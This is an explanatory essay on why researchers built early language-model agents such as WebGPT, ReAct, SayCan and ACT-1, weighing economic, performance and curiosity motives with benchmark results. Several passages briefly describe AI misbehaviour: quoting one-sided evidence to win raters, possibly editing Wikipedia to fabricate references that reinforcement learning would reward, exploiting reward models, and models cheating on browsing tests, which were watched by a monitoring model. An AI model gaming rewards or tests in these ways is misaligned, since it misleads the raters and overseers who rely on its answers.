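Seth Herd, whose 2023 essay prompted the comment that ends "Exactly as predicted", accepts Gwern's arguments and adds that a system that sets its own subgoals can solve problems too hard to tackle in one piece. It can work backwards from the goal, identifying what each step requires, until it reaches something it can do immediately. It can also divide a problem into parts and solve them separately. People depend on both methods, and Herd expects many kinds of AI to benefit from them.

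One objection to Herd's argument is that a tool can set subgoals too. Wei and colleagues had a language model write a plan for fetching an energy bar, and the plan was only text. Acting helps when the right subgoal depends on how an earlier one turned out. If a program is arranging a dinner for eight and the restaurant it chose is closed, it has to look for another and perhaps change the date. A tool that had planned the whole evening in advance would have to stop and wait for a person to report the problem. Herd's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect agents to do better on long tasks with surprises, but much less reason to expect it on questions a model can answer from memory.

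Herd does not present the systems of 2021 and 2022 as proof. He regards agency as a matter of degree, with a saw at one end, a person at the other, and chess programs and language models in between. In 2023 he thought that no existing AI both had long-range goals and made new plans to achieve them, and that the important part of the prediction still lay in the future.

### Claims without support from this case

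None of the commenters compared a model that can act with the same model when it can only answer, so their comments don't test the performance claim. The 2023 commenter simply assumed that more agency makes models "more useful". One supporter more cautiously wrote that the advantage might turn out to be huge, or so tiny that people would hardly use it.

There is also little support for the claim about reinforcement learning. The 2023 comment applies it to language models by using the broad definition, which includes imitation of human text. One participant in the evaluation thread instead credits imitation learning for ChatGPT's understanding of instructions. The DeepMind system that learned to use a keyboard and mouse fits the claim better, but it isn't one of the four systems.

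These systems were prototypes, and early buyers had reasons to hesitate before replacing tools with agents. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, called the first wave of language-model agents "toy examples". It argued that a program that sends emails or makes purchases puts its owner's reputation and money at risk, and that businesses are less willing than consumers to try something because it is fun.

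The remaining claim is that economic advantage drove the change. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, confidently states that laboratories are making AI agentic "because it makes business sense", since users want it and investors are excited about it. The evidence is mostly from 2025, such as OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's forecast that agents might "join the workforce" that year and a Microsoft conference devoted to agents. This is reasonable evidence about laboratories' motives in 2025, but it doesn't establish what their motives were in 2021.

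Adept's own words, from September 2022, are closer in time. New Savanna's *The near future of AI is action driven* (2022) quotes the company as writing that ACT-1 could do with one sentence what might take more than ten clicks in Salesforce, a program businesses use to manage their customers. This appeals to saved labour, much as one would expect from the economic argument. For the other three systems, supporters mostly infer the motive from the fact that people built them. One participant in these discussions, who expected someone to turn any question-answering AI into an agent very soon, thought agents would have more economic value, but added that people would do this even without the extra value, "just for the hell of it, because it's interesting".

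## The case that they showed researchers' curiosity and research aims

The people who built WebGPT, SayCan and ReAct hardly mentioned customers when they explained why they did so. They wrote about making a model's answers easier to check, letting robots use what language models know, and combining reasoning with action. The curiosity explanation is strongest if one accepts these reasons as stated. It is weakest for ACT-1, which a start-up built.

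### Why WebGPT collected references

Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton, Suchir Balaji and John Schulman jointly led the WebGPT project, according to their paper. Hilton, who has explained his reasons most fully, wrote in August 2022 that he had wanted to explore truthfulness and scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that is hard for people to check. The paper's acknowledgements fit this account. The team thanks Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, two researchers in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), for suggesting the project. It also thanks Dario Amodei, who had by then left OpenAI to co-found its rival Anthropic, for suggesting work on factual inaccuracy in language models.

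Human feedback can train a model to be truthful only if the people giving it can tell what is true. Suppose someone asks why cars rust faster near the sea. One answer is that salt water conducts electricity better, which speeds up the reaction. Another is that salt dissolves the paint. A rater who knows no chemistry has to look it up, and two raters who consult different websites may well disagree. If each answer comes with passages quoted from web pages, the rater can check whether the passages support the answer and whether the sources look trustworthy.

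Nakano and colleagues argue that this makes ratings more accurate. It also makes them more consistent, because it is easier to write clear instructions for checking a claim against a source than against the world. Consistency greatly reduces the number of raters needed. If each rater picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, identifying it with a given confidence takes about eight times as many raters as it would if each picked it 75% of the time. On the reinforcement learning podcast Talk RL, Schulman said that the questions ranged over science, history and current events, and that the raters didn't necessarily know anything about them. He thought they would have found it really hard to judge detailed answers without citations.

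Nakano and colleagues therefore had the model look things up partly so that people could supervise it, a purpose that appears in neither of Gwern's arguments. They acknowledged that rewarding a model for convincing raters gives it an incentive to quote one-sided evidence, and they saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. They suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim. They also worried that a model able to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would then reward this behavior.

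A month after the paper came out, Hilton (2022), in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, presented WebGPT as an early attempt at the larger goal of building a language model that rarely states "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known it. He called this goal a warm-up because people could plausibly reach it in a few years and it resembles the problem of making a far more capable AI do what people want. His rough targets were that 99.9% of the claims the model makes without hedging in ordinary use should be free of negligent falsehoods, and that 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should fail to draw one out of it in ten messages.

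In an interview with the science writer Chris Patrick, published as *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, Hilton said that "most of the benefit of WebGPT is practice". He also thought his motive had affected the design, and expected that a version of WebGPT aimed purely at making AI more capable would not have "focused nearly as much on human feedback". This is only his opinion, but it is useful evidence because it concerns what the team did as well as its motives.

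### Schulman's interest in agents

Schulman told Talk RL that the team had a second motive, which was to explore whether a language model could become "a kind of agent". The web has many essays and conversations but few records of people carrying out a task step by step. Nobody could be sure in advance that a model trained on web text would manage a long series of searches and clicks, but the team found that it could.

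The idea was older than GPT-3. Early on, OpenAI had a project called World of Bits, in which researchers tried to get software to do tasks on the web, such as finding a building's address. The software had to work from the pixels on the screen, which went badly, and the researchers dropped the project for a few years. Once they had models that could read text well, they could extract the text from web pages and try again.

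This is curiosity in the ordinary sense. It also complicates the story that people built a tool and later decided to turn it into an agent, since some of OpenAI's researchers had wanted an agent that could use the web from the start. According to Schulman, the difference between the two projects was that the models had become good enough.

### What the SayCan and ReAct teams wanted to know

The SayCan paper starts from the question of whether robots can use the knowledge of everyday tasks that language models absorb from the web. Ahn and colleagues explain that a language model has never observed the consequences of its advice. If someone has spilled a drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner whether or not there is one in the room. When asked how a robot would bring someone an apple, it may suggest going to a nearby shop and buying one. The team wanted to tie the model's suggestions to what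 a particular robot could do in its current situation.

These researchers already had an agent, a robot they had been training to pick things up and open drawers. SayCan gave it a planner that could handle vague requests, which fits the curiosity explanation. But a firm that hoped to sell household robots would have set its engineers the same problem, because buyers will want to make vague requests.

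Yao and colleagues open the ReAct paper by noting that people talk themselves through a task, and that this inner speech helps them keep track of it and change course. For example, a cook might notice that there is no salt and decide to use soy sauce, or realise that he doesn't know how to prepare dough and look it up. Researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models separately, and the team wanted to find out whether combining them would bring systematic benefits.

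Yao and colleagues gave their model commands for using Wikipedia that could mostly retrieve only a few sentences at a time, and only if the model supplied the exact name of a page. They acknowledge that this was significantly weaker than the best retrieval software available, but they wanted to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and to force the model to reason about what to look up. A company trying to sell the best possible answers would have had little reason to weaken its own search.

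### From text games to ReAct

The research behind ReAct began before GPT-3 existed. In his Princeton dissertation, *Language Agents*, Yao (2024) recalls that in 2018 a friend showed him the web page of Karthik Narasimhan, his future supervisor, and said that "this text game thing is very interesting". In a text game, the player reads a description of a scene and types what to do next. When Yao arrived at Princeton in 2019, he suggested to Narasimhan that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, "should just solve text games".

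The game *Zork I* recognises 697 words, which allows 697⁴, or more than 200 billion, four-word commands. Almost all of them are nonsense, so a program that tries commands at random makes almost no progress. Yao and his co-authors trained GPT-2 to propose a short list of sensible commands, using records of people playing. A reinforcement learning system then learned to choose among those commands. On 28 games that GPT-2 had not been trained on, the combined system scored 9.4% on average, against 5.6% for the best earlier system that had no special help from the games.

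A later experiment made Yao doubt that the reinforcement learning part understood anything. He and his colleagues replaced every description and command with a meaningless code, so that "move rug" became a string of digits and letters. The average score across 12 games rose slightly, from 21% to 25%, which suggested that the system had been memorising strings. By contrast, a person playing for the first time reasons that the door is nailed shut, so there may be something under the rug. Yao concluded that an agent should be able to reason in words, and that a thought could count as a special kind of action that informs the next decision without changing the environment. ReAct applies this idea by letting the model write thoughts between its commands.

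This history is probably the best evidence for the curiosity explanation. Although there was no commercial demand for a program that played *Zork*, a student who found that kind of game interesting tried a language model on it, noticed something odd in the results and followed it up.

Practical uses do come up later. Yao complains that methods developed on small, artificial games are often hard to transfer to the real world, and he argues for testing agents on websites and computer code instead. He calls such tasks "digital automation" and sees tremendous value in automating them to relieve people of tedious work. He wrote this in 2024, when commercial interest in agents was obvious, so some of it may be hindsight. But the ReAct paper of 2022 already included tests on a simulated shopping website.

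### Habryka's objection and Christiano's reply

Hilton described his motives in an online discussion about OpenAI in August 2022, but his account didn't satisfy Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka called WebGPT approximately "reinforcement learning on the internet" and thought this was one of the worst directions AI research could take, because training on the web strongly rewards a system for acting on its own initiative, and many of its actions there have permanent effects. His description is only loosely accurate, since the version that OpenAI rated best relied on imitation and best-of-n sampling. But the team did train some versions with reinforcement learning, and Habryka was mainly worried about what would come next.

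Christiano, who had helped suggest the project, replied that he would rather have "dumber models doing more useful things" than smarter models with fewer resources. Suppose a company wanted an assistant for hard scientific questions. It could train an enormously capable model that knows the answers, or give a weaker model a search engine. Christiano would choose the weaker model. He thought that most of the danger came from models clever enough to deceive people or to pursue their objectives in ways nobody understands. A model that could do great harm with web access could very likely do it without, so cutting off the web would make the model much less useful and very little safer. He also wanted researchers to see models misbehave early, while the failures still did little harm.

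The two also disagreed about WebGPT's share of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Christiano implied that it was less than 0.1%, while Habryka thought 1% was more reasonable. Habryka estimated that the project occupied 4–5% of OpenAI's research staff, and he believed it was close to commercial application and could greatly increase the economic returns from AI. Christiano granted that WebGPT might do harm by being "a cool thing to do with AI" that drew more people into the area, but he didn't think this outweighed the benefits.

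Christiano's argument gives a safety researcher a different reason to build agents from the one Gwern's buyers have, but both reasons depend on a model being more useful when it is allowed to do more. The buyers let the model they have do more so that they get more use out of it. Christiano lets a less capable model do more so that it can be as useful as a more capable one that does less.

Christiano also remarked that a world where powerful AI systems exist but nobody uses them for what they can do would not last long. He didn't say why, but the natural reading is that somebody will always want to put such systems to work, which is close to Gwern's prediction.

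### Where the motives overlap

Truthfulness is hard to separate from performance, because a model that makes fewer false statements gives better answers. Schulman told Talk RL that the WebGPT team began with trivia questions, to see whether web search would make the model more accurate. One would expect this kind of experiment if Gwern's performance argument were right. The team may have cared about accuracy for safety reasons, but it still gave the model a browser hoping to get better answers.

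Commercial considerations also play some part in Hilton's programme. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, he acknowledges that truthfulness is economically valuable, but counts this as a drawback because it may attract investment in larger models. He also requires his truthful model to be competitive with the best systems of its day, because a very capable AI that does what people want would have to be competitive too. A safety researcher who accepts this will find it hard to ignore whatever makes rival systems more useful, including the ability to act.

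The stated aim also doesn't fully explain the system's design. The need to check answers explains why WebGPT gives references, but not why the model chooses its own searches and links. Raters could have compared answers with sources just as well if a fixed program had done the searching. Hilton noted that other approaches to truthful AI involve less interaction with the outside world. Nakano and colleagues give more practical reasons for their design: search engines are already powerful and up to date, people are good at using them, and a model can copy how they do it. Schulman's interest in agents explains the rest of the design.

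Hilton and Schulman may also have emphasised different things because they had different audiences. Hilton was writing for people worried about AI safety, some of them critical of OpenAI, while Schulman was talking to people interested in reinforcement learning. Both accounts could be true. The acknowledgements to Barnes, Christiano and Amodei appeared months before the argument with Habryka, so Hilton didn't invent the safety motive to answer him.

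Even sincere researchers need an employer who will fund their work, however, and WebGPT was expensive. The team collected around 21,500 comparisons between answers, and Schulman said that one comparison might take a rater half an hour. If that was typical, the comparisons alone took more than 10,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work for one person. An organisation that spends this much expects to gain something, but the amount spent doesn't show whether the expected gain was safer models, a better reputation or a future product.

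Schulman did say that after GPT-3 he saw making language models "actually useful" as the next frontier. Hilton spent the first half of 2022 on a conversational version of WebGPT and passed it on to Schulman when he left OpenAI. According to *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, it eventually became ChatGPT. This looks like a research project turning into a product within a year. But ChatGPT, OpenAI's first great commercial success with this line of work, could not browse the web when it came out in November 2022, and browsing was what had made WebGPT resemble an agent.

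### Curiosity, safety research and publication

The word "curiosity" covers motives that would lead researchers to behave differently. Someone who is simply curious wants to know whether something can be done, and would accept a clear "no" as an answer. Schulman's question about multi-step tasks and Yao's interest in text games both showed this kind of curiosity. Curiosity explains well why people tried to make language models act as soon as they could, but it explains less well why an organisation would keep paying for the work once it had the answer.

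Safety researchers want a particular result, and they may have reasons to stop. Hilton thought researchers should hesitate before training models on tasks that require real effects on the world. Nakano and colleagues wrote that developers of more capable models should have to give stronger proof of safety before connecting them to the web, even during training. Their concern for safety could just as easily have led them to build a tool. They built WebGPT instead because they judged the risk very low and found references useful for supervision.

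Researchers also compete to publish, which requires results that are new and preferably better than anyone else's. Yao and colleagues, as is usual, point to a gap in earlier studies and report that ReAct beat specially trained systems on two tests, by 34 and 10 percentage points. Wanting to publish doesn't make their interest in the question any less real, and most scientists have both motives. But a researcher who cared only about publishing would build agents whenever acting raised the scores, and would hurry in case another laboratory got there first. This competitive pressure doesn't depend on customers, so the performance argument could correctly explain why someone built an agent even if nobody ever paid for one.

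## Did acting make language models better at answering questions?

According to Gwern's performance argument, a system that can choose its actions will do better even at a tool's own job, which for a language model is answering questions. WebGPT and ReAct offer a test of this, because both compare a model that can look things up before answering with the same model answering from memory. The results support Gwern only in part. Browsing clearly helped GPT-3 answer trivia questions. Searching Wikipedia helped PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, check claims, but it did not help with questions that required several facts, at least until the researchers added a rule for when to rely on memory.

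### How WebGPT found its answers

Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3 a browser made entirely of text. At each step the model received a summary with the question, part of the current page and a list of its past actions. It had no other memory of what it had done. It then had to write one of these commands:

- search Bing for a phrase
- follow a numbered link
- find some text on the page
- scroll, return to the top or go back a page
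- quote a passage, which the software saved with the page's title and domain
- stop browsing, either to answer or because the question was nonsensical or controversial

Browsing ended when the model stopped it or reached a limit, which was 100 commands in the main tests. The software then showed the model the question and the quotes it had saved, and the model wrote an answer of about a paragraph. If it had saved no quotes, it could not answer. WebGPT therefore wasn't quite the agent in Gwern's superset proof, which can always choose to answer without doing anything else.

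Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One question in the test set was why society decided that certain words were "bad". Contractors recorded 6,209 demonstrations of how to research such questions, then made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers, most of them written by models. A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10, so the comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours in total. Schulman recalled that each comparison took half an hour, which would make the total about three times as large.

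In the full comparison procedure, contractors checked whether the quotes supported the claims in each answer and rated several other qualities before giving a verdict. For most of the project, they had to complete all of these steps only 10% of the time, and otherwise only the verdict was required. Training used only the verdict (better, worse or equally good). Two contractors who judged the same pair agreed 73% of the time, so the reward model learned from fairly noisy judgments.

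### WebGPT against people and against GPT-3

The best version of WebGPT combined imitation with best-of-64 sampling. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, with ties counting as half. This comparison doesn't measure the value of browsing, because the demonstrators had used the same browser. Nakano and colleagues take the result as evidence for the value of human feedback, since imitation alone would probably not have beaten the demonstrators.

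Raters also preferred WebGPT's answer to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. The team removed WebGPT's references, hired new raters and gave them only brief instructions. An earlier system, which retrieved documents without browsing, had won 23% of such comparisons, though it used much less computing power than even the smallest WebGPT. The team considered the Reddit test less meaningful than the comparison with demonstrators. Many questions on the forum get only a few careless answers, and people go there more for original explanations than for summaries of what is already on the web. The Reddit test also doesn't show how well GPT-3 would have done without the browser.

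WebGPT and GPT-3 were both tested on TruthfulQA, whose questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, invite false answers based on common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The second figure matters because a model can avoid falsehoods by refusing to answer. With one of its two prompts, the largest GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. Every size of WebGPT beat every size of GPT-3 on both measures, but WebGPT still did worse than people.

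However, WebGPT and GPT-3 differed in more than the browser. WebGPT had learned from thousands of demonstrations, and its answers were the ones a reward model scored highest among several, whereas GPT-3 had only a prompt. People graded WebGPT's answers while software graded GPT-3's, and about 3% of WebGPT's answers were accidentally blank and counted as true. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the training, the selection or the grading.

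Browsing could also make an answer worse. One question was whether a wish will succeed if you dream of doing something and then wish for it. GPT-3 declined to comment, but WebGPT used an unreliable website and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

### Separating browsing from human preferences

An appendix to the WebGPT paper contains a much fairer comparison, using a set of short trivia questions called TriviaQA. Nakano and colleagues tested the version of WebGPT that had learned only by imitation, with one attempt at each question and no reward model. Because WebGPT tends to write a paragraph, they also trained a copy of GPT-3 on 256 questions to turn WebGPT's output into a short answer. They trained a second copy on the same number of questions without WebGPT's output, so it had to answer from memory.

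The table gives the percentage of correct answers. It also includes UnitedQA-E, one version of the best earlier system. "Overlap" means that TriviaQA's training set contains the same question or answer.

| Questions | GPT-3 from memory | GPT-3 with WebGPT's output | UnitedQA-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58.7 | 69.5 | 68.9 |
| Question overlaps | 75.9 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Neither question nor answer overlaps | 39.0 | 52.4 | 44.3 |

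Browsing raised the overall score by almost 11 points, and human preferences did not contribute to this gain. WebGPT had other advantages over GPT-3. It had learned from 143 demonstrations on TriviaQA questions and thousands on other questions, and it used more computing time per answer. But a few thousand demonstrations could hardly have taught it enough facts to explain such a large gain. It most likely found the answers on the web.

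This is good evidence that looking things up improves answers. It doesn't establish that the model has to decide for itself what to look up, and by 2021 researchers already had systems that retrieved information without deciding much at all. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) and a similar system called REALM both date from 2020. Software of this kind turns the question and every passage in a collection into lists of numbers. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score for each passage. The probability of choosing a passage is proportional to e raised to that score:

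p(passage | question) ∝ exp(score)

If one passage scores 5 and another scores 3, the first is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be chosen. The language model then writes an answer using the retrieved passages. It doesn't use what it finds to write a new search, as WebGPT can. A person could reasonably regard such a system as a tool that can look up documents.

UnitedQA also retrieves passages from a fixed collection. Its best version answered 70.5% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, one point more than WebGPT, with far less computing power. WebGPT's freedom to browse may still have helped. UnitedQA had trained on far more TriviaQA questions, which probably explains why it did better on questions that were in its training data. On entirely new questions, UnitedQA-E was eight points behind WebGPT, but WebGPT also had a much larger language model and access to the live web.

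A cleaner experiment would have run one Bing search for each question, pasted the top results into GPT-3's prompt and given GPT-3 comparable training. If WebGPT had still answered better, the obvious explanation would be its choices of what to search for and read. Nakano and colleagues did not report such an experiment. WebGPT therefore supports a weak form of the performance claim, that models answer better with access to the web, but it doesn't show whether they also need to choose what to search for and read.

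### How ReAct answers a question

ReAct comes closer to testing that freedom, because the model has to plan its searches in writing. The table below follows one of the examples that Yao and colleagues wrote by hand to show PaLM the method. The question asks for the elevation of the area into which the eastern part of the Colorado orogeny extends. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.)

| Thought | Command | Observation |
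|---|---|---|
| Find the area first, then its elevation. | Search for "Colorado orogeny" | It was a period of mountain building in and around Colorado. |
| This doesn't mention the eastern sector. | Look up "eastern sector" on the page | The eastern sector extends into the High Plains. |
| Now find the elevation of the High Plains. | Search for "High Plains" | The name can refer to two different regions. |
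| The one in the United States is needed. | Search for "High Plains (United States)" | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet. |
| That answers the question. | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | |

The model predicts its next command from text that includes its earlier thoughts, so a thought such as "the one in the United States is needed" makes a suitable search more likely. ReAct lets the model choose either a command or a thought. In the paper's notation, the model chooses from A ∪ L, where A is the set of commands and L is the set of all possible pieces of language.

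For its main tests, the team put a few hand-written examples like this one in PaLM's prompt, followed by a new question, without retraining the model. To find out what each part of the examples contributed, the team then removed some of the parts. The model learned only to search when the examples had no thoughts, and only to reason when they had no commands or observations, which is chain-of-thought prompting. When the examples had none of the three, it answered directly.

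### ReAct's results on two sets of questions

The team used six examples for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from at least two passages of Wikipedia. It used three for FEVER, in which the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information to tell. For this experiment, the model received only the question or claim. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

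| Method | Searches Wikipedia? | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | No | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | No | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Acting only | Yes | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | Yes | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 attempts | No | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct first, majority vote if it fails | Sometimes | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote first, ReAct if the vote is split | Sometimes | 34.2 | 64.6 |

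Yao and colleagues found that searching improved accuracy on FEVER, as Gwern would expect. It added about two points when the model wrote no reasoning and almost five when it did. A small detail can decide whether a FEVER claim is true or false, so it helps to check the text.

On HotpotQA, there is no sign that searching helped, even though two or three searches ought to be ideal for its questions. ReAct scored two points below chain of thought, and also below standard prompting, where the model just states an answer. A two-point gap is small enough to be chance. In another experiment, on a random set of 500 questions, the same model with ReAct scored 29.4, two points higher than in the main test. The results therefore don't establish that searching does harm on HotpotQA.

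To find out why, the team examined 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from each method. Invented facts were the main cause of chain of thought's errors, accounting for 56% of them. ReAct, which had access to Wikipedia, had no failures of this kind in the sample. Errors of reasoning made up 47% of its failures, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thought and command. Another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful.

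The researchers also checked whether the correct answers rested on correct reasoning. The reasoning was correct for 94% of ReAct's correct answers and 86% of those from chain of thought. If these rates hold across the main scores, each method answered about 25% or 26% of the questions correctly for sound reasons, and the gap between them disappears. However, the rates come from only 50 answers each. ReAct also lost some marks unfairly. For example, when asked about the size of a hotel, it found the current figure on Wikipedia, but the official answer was out of date.

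The best results came from combining ReAct with chain of thought. One arrangement ran ReAct first and switched to a majority vote among 21 chain-of-thought answers if ReAct hadn't finished within a set number of steps. The other started with the vote and switched to ReAct if no answer got at least half the votes. The first arrangement scored 35.1 on HotpotQA, nearly six points above plain chain of thought. Most of that improvement came from voting, which scored 33.4 on its own, so searching added less than two points. On FEVER, the better of the two arrangements scored about four points higher than voting alone.

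Gwern's superset proof assumes that an agent can learn to stop acting where actions don't help. PaLM didn't learn this from six examples, so the programmers supplied a fixed rule for when to search and when to answer from memory. With that rule, the ability to search did improve the answers, so a better policy existed, as Gwern argued.

Training narrowed this gap. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 of ReAct's attempts that had ended in a correct answer and trained two smaller versions of PaLM to copy them. They trained other copies on the other methods in the same way. ReAct had been the worst of the four basic methods for these small models, which struggled to learn both reasoning and searching from a prompt, but after training it was the best. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on ReAct beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the 62-billion model trained on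 ReAct beat every prompting method on the full 540-billion model. The models trained to answer from memory improved much less. The team argues that this is because they could only memorise more facts, some of them false, whereas the others learned how to look facts up.

This result is the best evidence in either paper for the performance claim. The same models received the same kind of training with and without the ability to act, and the ones that could act gave better answers. But as with WebGPT, there was no comparison with a version that received the relevant passages from a fixed search program. Specially trained systems also did far better than any of these prompting methods, scoring 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER.

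### Why household tasks and shopping don't test the claim

ReAct's most striking results came from two other tests, neither of which involves answering questions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, where the program has to complete chores such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. In the best of six trials, ReAct completed 71% of 134 games it hadn't seen before, compared with 45% in the best trial with acting alone. An earlier system, trained to imitate 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, completed 37%.

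WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. The program receives a request, such as one for a nightstand with drawers, a nickel finish and a price below $140, and has to find and buy something suitable. ReAct met every requirement in 40% of cases, compared with 30% for acting alone and about 60% for expert human shoppers.

Every system in these tests was an agent. A system that can only give advice would score nothing, however good its advice, because it can't carry out a task such as putting a sheet of paper under a lamp. The tests show that an agent does better if it reasons in writing, which is a different claim from Gwern's. A tool could compete only if a person carried out its suggestions, and a fair comparison would then have to count that person's time. Yao and colleagues had no reason to run such a test, because they wanted to know how reasoning affects action.

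### How much reinforcement learning added

Gwern expected agents to be reinforcement-learning systems. WebGPT's designers tried this by training the imitation model further, rewarding it at the end of each attempt according to the reward model's score. They subtracted a penalty if it drifted too far from its original behavior, because a model trained heavily to raise its score can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

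The results were modest. Raters preferred the version with reinforcement learning to plain imitation 58% of the time, and best-of-64 sampling without reinforcement learning 68% of the time. Combining them was hardly better than sampling alone, so Nakano and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their main evaluations.

These percentages can be converted to points on the reward model's scale. If people prefer one system's answers with probability p, the difference in score is ln(p / (1 − p)). That gives 0.32 points for reinforcement learning and 0.75 for best-of-64 sampling. The team found that doubling the number of demonstrations added about 0.13 points, as measured by a reward model. By this rough standard, reinforcement learning helped more than two doublings of the demonstrations would, but best-of-64 sampling, a much simpler method, helped more than twice as much as reinforcement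 learning.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 sampling did better than reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and judge afterwards which were useful. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's behaviour less varied, so it explores less. The reward model had also learned mostly from answers by models trained without reinforcement learning, which may have made it easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. Much of the advantage that reinforcement learning first seemed to have over imitation disappeared once the team tuned the imitation model properly. Reinforcement learning does need less computation to answer each question, because the model browses once instead of 64 times.

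ReAct did not use reinforcement learning. Its main experiments used a PaLM model that had learned to predict text. Its later training was partly like trial and error, because it selected successful attempts, but the models only learned to imitate them. A version of GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions did slightly better with ReAct than PaLM did, scoring 30.8 against 29.4 on the same 500 questions. On WebShop, an earlier system trained by imitation succeeded in 29.1% of cases, and in 28.7% after reinforcement learning on more than 10,000 further instructions.

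In the two systems that answered questions, reinforcement learning was either a minor addition or absent. This evidence from 2021 and 2022 goes against the claim about method. Still, Yao and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that reinforcement learning might produce stronger agents, and later researchers pursued the idea.

### Models trained to use tools in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced o3 and o4-mini, which had learned to use tools by reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained them both to operate tools and to decide when a tool would help. PaLM lacked the second ability when it searched for every question. OpenAI's listed contributors include Reiichiro Nakano and Shunyu Yao, who had helped to lead WebGPT and ReAct respectively.

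The models can search the web, run Python programs and work with images. In the system card, a document on the models and their safety, OpenAI (2025) explains that the models use these tools within their chains of thought. A result can therefore change the rest of the reasoning before the user sees an answer. In one of the company's examples, someone asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's. The model finds public data, writes a program to forecast use and draws a graph. If the first search finds too little, the model can search again.

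On the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, o4-mini got 99.5% of the answers right on its first attempt when it could use Python, and o3 got 98.4%. OpenAI describes this as an improvement from tool use, but warns against comparing the scores with those of models without tools, since a computer makes the competition considerably easier. That warning is fair if the aim is to measure mathematical ability. But the computer's help supports Gwern's argument, because a model that can choose to run a calculation gets more answers right than one that has to do it all in text.

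Web access makes such tests harder to interpret, because the model may find the answers online. For its tests with browsing, OpenAI blocked websites where models had cheated before and used another model to look for suspicious behaviour. WebGPT's designers had already removed Reddit from the search results and blocked pages that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

OpenAI's announcement also doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from everything else that had improved since 2021. Smaller research projects from the same year are more informative. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a model that learns to search while it reasons, with no human demonstrations of the steps, whereas WebGPT had needed thousands of recorded browsing sessions to get started. The model makes several attempts at each question, and the training method compares their rewards. If a right answer earns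 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. Training makes the choices in the two attempts above that average, including their searches, more likely, and those in the six below it less likely.

The change is probably due in part to the kind of reward. WebGPT's reward came from a model that predicted which of two long explanations people would prefer, and such predictions are easy to exploit. A short factual question has a known answer, so software can check the result directly. Language models had also become much better by 2025, so trial and error produced more successes to learn from.

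Some of this later work also makes the comparison that was missing from WebGPT and ReAct. *Search-R1* (2025) compares a model trained to search with models that answer from memory, models that are given retrieved passages, and a model that has learned to reason by reinforcement learning but cannot search. All start from the same language models, and those that use retrieval share the same search software and documents. This design can separate the benefit of the retrieved information from the benefits of training and of letting the model choose its own searches.

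*R-Search* (2025) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning to search did up to 37.2% better than ordinary retrieval or no search on questions that require several facts. Some of that gain may come from the training, because ordinary retrieval involves no reinforcement learning. But systems that kept alternating between search and reasoning also did worse than the trained model, partly because they retrieved irrelevant passages. This suggests that choosing when to search matters as well as searching often. On questions that needed only one fact, a more elaborate form of retrieval without this training was competitive with the trained model.

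## Was there economic demand for systems that act?

Gwern expected people to want agents that do much more than search before answering. His economic argument is about carrying out tasks, which was the sole purpose of SayCan and ACT-1. SayCan moved objects around a kitchen, and ACT-1 operated business software.

"Demand" for systems that act can mean that investors fund a company because they expect people to want its product, that customers pay for the product, or that the system saves labour by carrying out steps a person would otherwise have to perform or approve. Any of these can exist without the others. Investors often fund products that nobody buys, and a system that saves labour may cost more than the labour it saves.

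### How SayCan chose each step

The robot had wheels and one arm, and it had learned short skills, such as picking up a can or going to the table, each with a description in plain English. Ahn and colleagues gave PaLM the user's request and had it score every description as the next step in a reply beginning "I would: 1." PaLM could choose only from this list, so it could not suggest a skill the robot lacked, such as vacuuming.

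A second neural network estimated how likely each skill was to succeed in the robot's current situation. This network was a value function, which in reinforcement learning predicts how much reward will follow an action in a given situation. Because the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, the prediction could serve as a probability of success. Picking up an apple, for example, received a high value when the robot's camera showed an apple and a low one when it showed an empty room.

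SayCan multiplied the two numbers. For a request i, a situation s and a skill k,

score(k) = p(k is a useful next step | i) × p(k succeeds | s).

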